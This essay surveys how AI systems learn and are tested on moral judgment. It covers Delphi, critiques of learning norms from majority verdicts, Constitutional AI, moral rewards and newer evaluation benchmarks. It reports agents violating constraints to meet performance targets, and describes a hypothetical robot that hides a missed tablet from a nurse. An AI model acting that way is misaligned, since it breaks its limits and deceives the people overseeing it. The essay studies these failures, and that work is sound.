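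A model can predict people's choices in familiar cases without reasoning as they do. If most of the parents in the training data have one or two children, a rule that adds weight for each child and a rule that applies a threshold to the number of children give nearly the same predictions. Their predictions differ when a parent of eight joins the waiting list, and the surgeon might most want help with a case like that.

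### Delphi and 1.7 million judgments

Kidney models compare patients on features that researchers have chosen. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, accepts any short description of an act and replies with a class (good, bad or up to the individual) and a phrase such as "It's rude". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe how they combined existing data sets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments made mostly by educated white Americans working online. They then trained UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions, to predict these judgments.

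Delphi's answers matched people's judgments for 92.8% of test examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 when it was given no examples. The scoring counted "good" and "up to the individual" as the same answer. When Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on only one in a thousand of the examples, it still reached 86.9%. Much of its accuracy probably came from its earlier training, since the remaining examples added only about six points.

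Delphi also adjusts to context. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On 259 new situations written to test this, it was 16.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3. When an added detail changed people's verdicts, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, but by a matching amount only 74.5% of the time.

Delphi makes some errors that people rarely make. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's creators said it had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. It also called eating with the left hand in India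 normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

To measure bias in Delphi, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. Its rejection rate was highest, at 6.1%, for statements about people's economic status. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have these rights, Delphi rejected only 0.2%. Some of the original rejections may therefore have been predictions about how the world treats poor people rather than judgments about how it should treat them. A robot that learned from such data could easily mistake a common injustice for a moral norm.

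Jiang and colleagues tried two fixes. They collected new judgments on 78,131 questions that visitors had put to Delphi's public website, many of them about race and gender, which cut the share of rights that Delphi rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid that breaks a description into parts, collects verdicts on the parts from Delphi and from ten moral rules, and looks for the largest consistent set of verdicts. For "mass genocide for greater good", for example, Delphi's verdict was neutral, but the rule against killing helped the hybrid reach a negative one. The hybrid did 3.7% better on such provocative questions and 2% worse on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues conclude that learning from examples is promising but needs principles imposed from above, and that Delphi isn't ready to be an authoritative guide for anyone.

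### From a survey to a verdict

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to this approach altogether. Some of their objections concern the data. Delphi outputs "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral, and a short text leaves out most of the context. Their main objection, which would apply even with perfect data, is that such a system turns a description of people's opinions into a norm.

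The training method shows where this happens. It adjusts the model to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible, by minimising

−Σ log p(judgment | situation)

If 60% of people call an act wrong and 40% call it acceptable, the best the model can do is to give "wrong" a probability of 0.6, which only summarises a survey. If the system then prints just the most probable answer, it tells every user that the act is wrong and hides the disagreement. A designer could print the percentages instead, and nobody would mistake those for a ruling. But a care-home robot must either report a missed tablet or not, so somebody still has to decide what it should do when people disagree.

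Disagreement also makes the labels less reliable. If a third of the population would call an act wrong, at least two of three randomly chosen labellers will do so 26% of the time. A data set that keeps only the majority's answer would then record the act as wrong, with no sign that most people disagree. Keeping all three answers preserves some evidence of the disagreement, but not the reasons for it.

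Majority verdicts can even contradict each other when every labeller is consistent. Imagine that three labellers judge a robot that told a nurse about a refused tablet. They agree that it did wrong only if it had promised silence and such a promise is binding:

| Labeller | Did it promise? | Is such a promise binding? | Did it do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
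| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model trained on the majority's answers learns both that the robot broke a binding promise and that it did nothing wrong. This is a simple version of the inconsistency that Talat and colleagues expect from building a norm from conflicting judgments.

Talat and colleagues also deny that an average moral judgment is likely to be correct. When a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, the average was very close, and scales could confirm it. Moral judgments can't be checked this way, and the majority has often been wrong, as when it supported slavery. Moral views improve when people argue with accepted ones, but nobody can argue with Delphi, and no particular person is responsible for its answers. They would prefer machines with specific safety features that require no grasp of ethics, like seat belts in a car. In a care home, that could mean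 a medicine drawer that opens only for a nurse. This is good advice for many dangers, but it doesn't help the robot decide whether to remind a resident a second time.

Jiang and colleagues answer such criticism only in general terms. They say that Delphi predicts judgments without endorsing them, that starting from principles would give researchers' own values even more influence, and that societies agree on many moral matters despite their differences. They take their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for patterns in people's judgments of particular cases. Rawls later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgments, a process he called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues see their hybrid as a step towards it.

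Anyone who gives this reply concedes much of what Talat and colleagues say about averages, since the principles are meant to overrule popular prejudice. But someone has to choose the principles, and the hybrid's ten rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert rather than a popular vote. The hybrid's verdicts are easier to contest, though, because a user can see and correct the rule or part of the description that led to a verdict. Rawls's original procedure also relied on judges he considered competent, whereas Delphi learned from whoever took the job. Choosing competent judges would bring back McGrath's problem of identifying moral experts.

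### Training a language model's character

Today's general-purpose language models are trained on far more moral discussion than the Norm Bank contains, so their developers spend less effort on collecting verdicts and more on shaping how the models behave. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) introduced a method that uses written principles and the model's own feedback. The model answers a request, criticises its answer using a principle, and rewrites the answer. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices provide the reward for further training.

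In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It describes the character and values Anthropic hopes the models will have, and mostly explains reasons instead of giving rules, although it includes a few absolute prohibitions. A document like this can cover situations that nobody has labelled. It also depends on the model's existing understanding of words like "honest", as did the one-line instructions to be virtuous in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*.

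That dependence can hide mistakes, as with the robot that tells a nurse "Nobody complained" to conceal a missed tablet. If the model treats honesty as only avoiding false statements, it will not criticise this answer and may rank it above a more awkward truth. The same misunderstanding affects the answer, the criticism and the reward, so none of them corrects the others. A human reviewer might notice the mistake, but only if the developers send some of these answers to people.

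Developers can also state a moral reward explicitly. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with a small language model playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward penalised the model for betraying a partner who had just cooperated. Another was the sum of both players' points. For example, if mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, and betrayal earns the betrayer 4 and the victim 0, betrayal raises the betrayer's score but lowers the total from 6 to 4. Models that had learned to play selfishly could unlearn this when given a moral reward, and some of the strategies learned from moral rewards carried over to other simple games.

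A short formula calculates the reward, so nobody had to label thousands of cases. But the formula works because the game's program records who cooperated and how many points each player received. A robot in a care home would have to work out whether a resident's silence counts as cooperation before it could use such a formula.

### Good answers and the reasons behind them

Many people rate the moral advice of language models highly. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports on a comparison with a professional, and Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. This evidence is about what models say when people give them cases, and it doesn't show whether a model would do as well on a case unlike any it has read about.

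In 2026, *Nature* published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities. The paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The difference matters for safety as well as philosophy, because a model that responds to the right considerations is more likely to answer appropriately when those considerations appear in a new combination.

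Familiar tests can't reveal the difference. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the roadmap, told the university magazine UAB Reporter (2026) that researchers need questions that are new to the models. The roadmap includes a case in which artificial insemination makes a father his child's half-brother, as would happen if a man donated sperm to his son and daughter-in-law. A model that matches surface features might treat this as incest, although no relatives have had sex.

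Researchers can also alter a familiar case and see whether the verdict changes when it should:

| What the tester changes | If the model has learned the mapping | If it recalls a familiar answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or answer format | The verdict stays the same | The verdict may change |
| A few words that alter the moral facts | The verdict changes | The verdict may stay the same |
| Adds irrelevant details | The verdict stays the same | The details may mislead it |
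| Uses a case unlike any published one | It applies the relevant reasons | It borrows the verdict on a similar-looking case |

Testers need both rewordings that preserve the moral facts and edits that change them. A model that never changes its verdict would pass every test of rewording, and one that changes it after any edit would pass every test in which the moral facts differ. Scoring related cases together also helps. If a test pairs each familiar case with an altered one that has the opposite answer, a model that always gives the familiar answer gets half the cases right but no complete pairs. A model that is right about each case 90% of the time, independently, gets 81% of the pairs right.

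*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) used altered cases in this way. Two years earlier, Dillion and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings. The scenarios came from published studies, so the model's training data may have included them or discussions of them. The 2025 paper made small changes to the wording that greatly changed the meaning. For example, replacing "cats" with "rats" in a sentence about setting traps changes many people's judgment. People's ratings shifted much more than those of the models, even CENTAUR, which other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments.

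Models can also change their verdicts when nothing relevant has changed. According to UAB Reporter, the roadmap cites a study in which models gave substantially different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply. Even a fairly steady model can often fail if scoring requires it to judge every wording of a case correctly. If a model judges 95% of wordings correctly and its errors are independent, it will judge all ten wordings of a case correctly only about 60% of the time.

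The person writing the test has to know which changes are relevant. The day of the week doesn't affect whether a lie is wrong, so the tester can safely vary the day. But the time of sunset mattered to the resident who was fasting, and a tester who assumed it was irrelevant would mark a model wrong for taking it into account.

### Finding what matters in a long story

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that tested the ethical competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. They found that most tests checked whether a model's verdict matched people's on carefully prepared cases. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that the tests define moral competence differently, and so lead to different conclusions about the same kind of model. Some, for example, adapt questionnaires that psychologists designed for people.

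In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried to measure several parts of moral judgment separately, asking whether a model identifies the relevant features of a case, weighs them sensibly, gives reasons, reaches a coherent verdict and notices when information is missing. In their first reported results, from June 2025, six leading models generally did better than ordinary people on standard cases. The researchers then wrote new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several of the models did significantly worse than people.

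This reversal suggests that standard cases had made the task easier for the models by leaving out everything irrelevant. This fits the NormAct results, where a description of the relevant facts more than tripled how often Gemini 3 Pro followed a norm. The models that Kilov and colleagues first tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may handle the longer cases better, but a high score on short cases wouldn't show that they do.

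Researchers can also look beyond a model's verdict and grade its reasoning. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) contains 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria that experts wrote for judging models' reasoning, such as whether it mentions a particular person's interests. This approach suits cases where thoughtful people reach different conclusions, because a model can score well without matching a single approved verdict. Models' scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict their scores on *MoReBench*. However, the criteria can't show whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

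### Different cultures and different conduct

A verdict that is right in one place may be wrong in another. Delphi labelled kissing on the cheek in greeting as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but its mistake about eating with the left hand showed that it had learned only some of these differences. Haas and colleagues think that models used worldwide may need evaluations written for particular cultures, perhaps through an international effort. A test with one answer for each case would penalise a model that adapts correctly to local custom. But testers also need cases where the local custom is unjust, and people will disagree about which customs are.

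A model that can judge an action correctly by the standards of the right culture may still act wrongly. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* gives agents performance targets that they can reach by violating a constraint. Across 12 models, the share of runs in which an agent did so ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%. When the researchers later showed the models their own actions in a separate step, the models often judged those actions unethical.

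These models could produce the right verdict when asked, but that verdict didn't govern what they did while pursuing a target. A care-home robot with the same fault could correctly classify falsifying medicine records as wrong and still falsify them.
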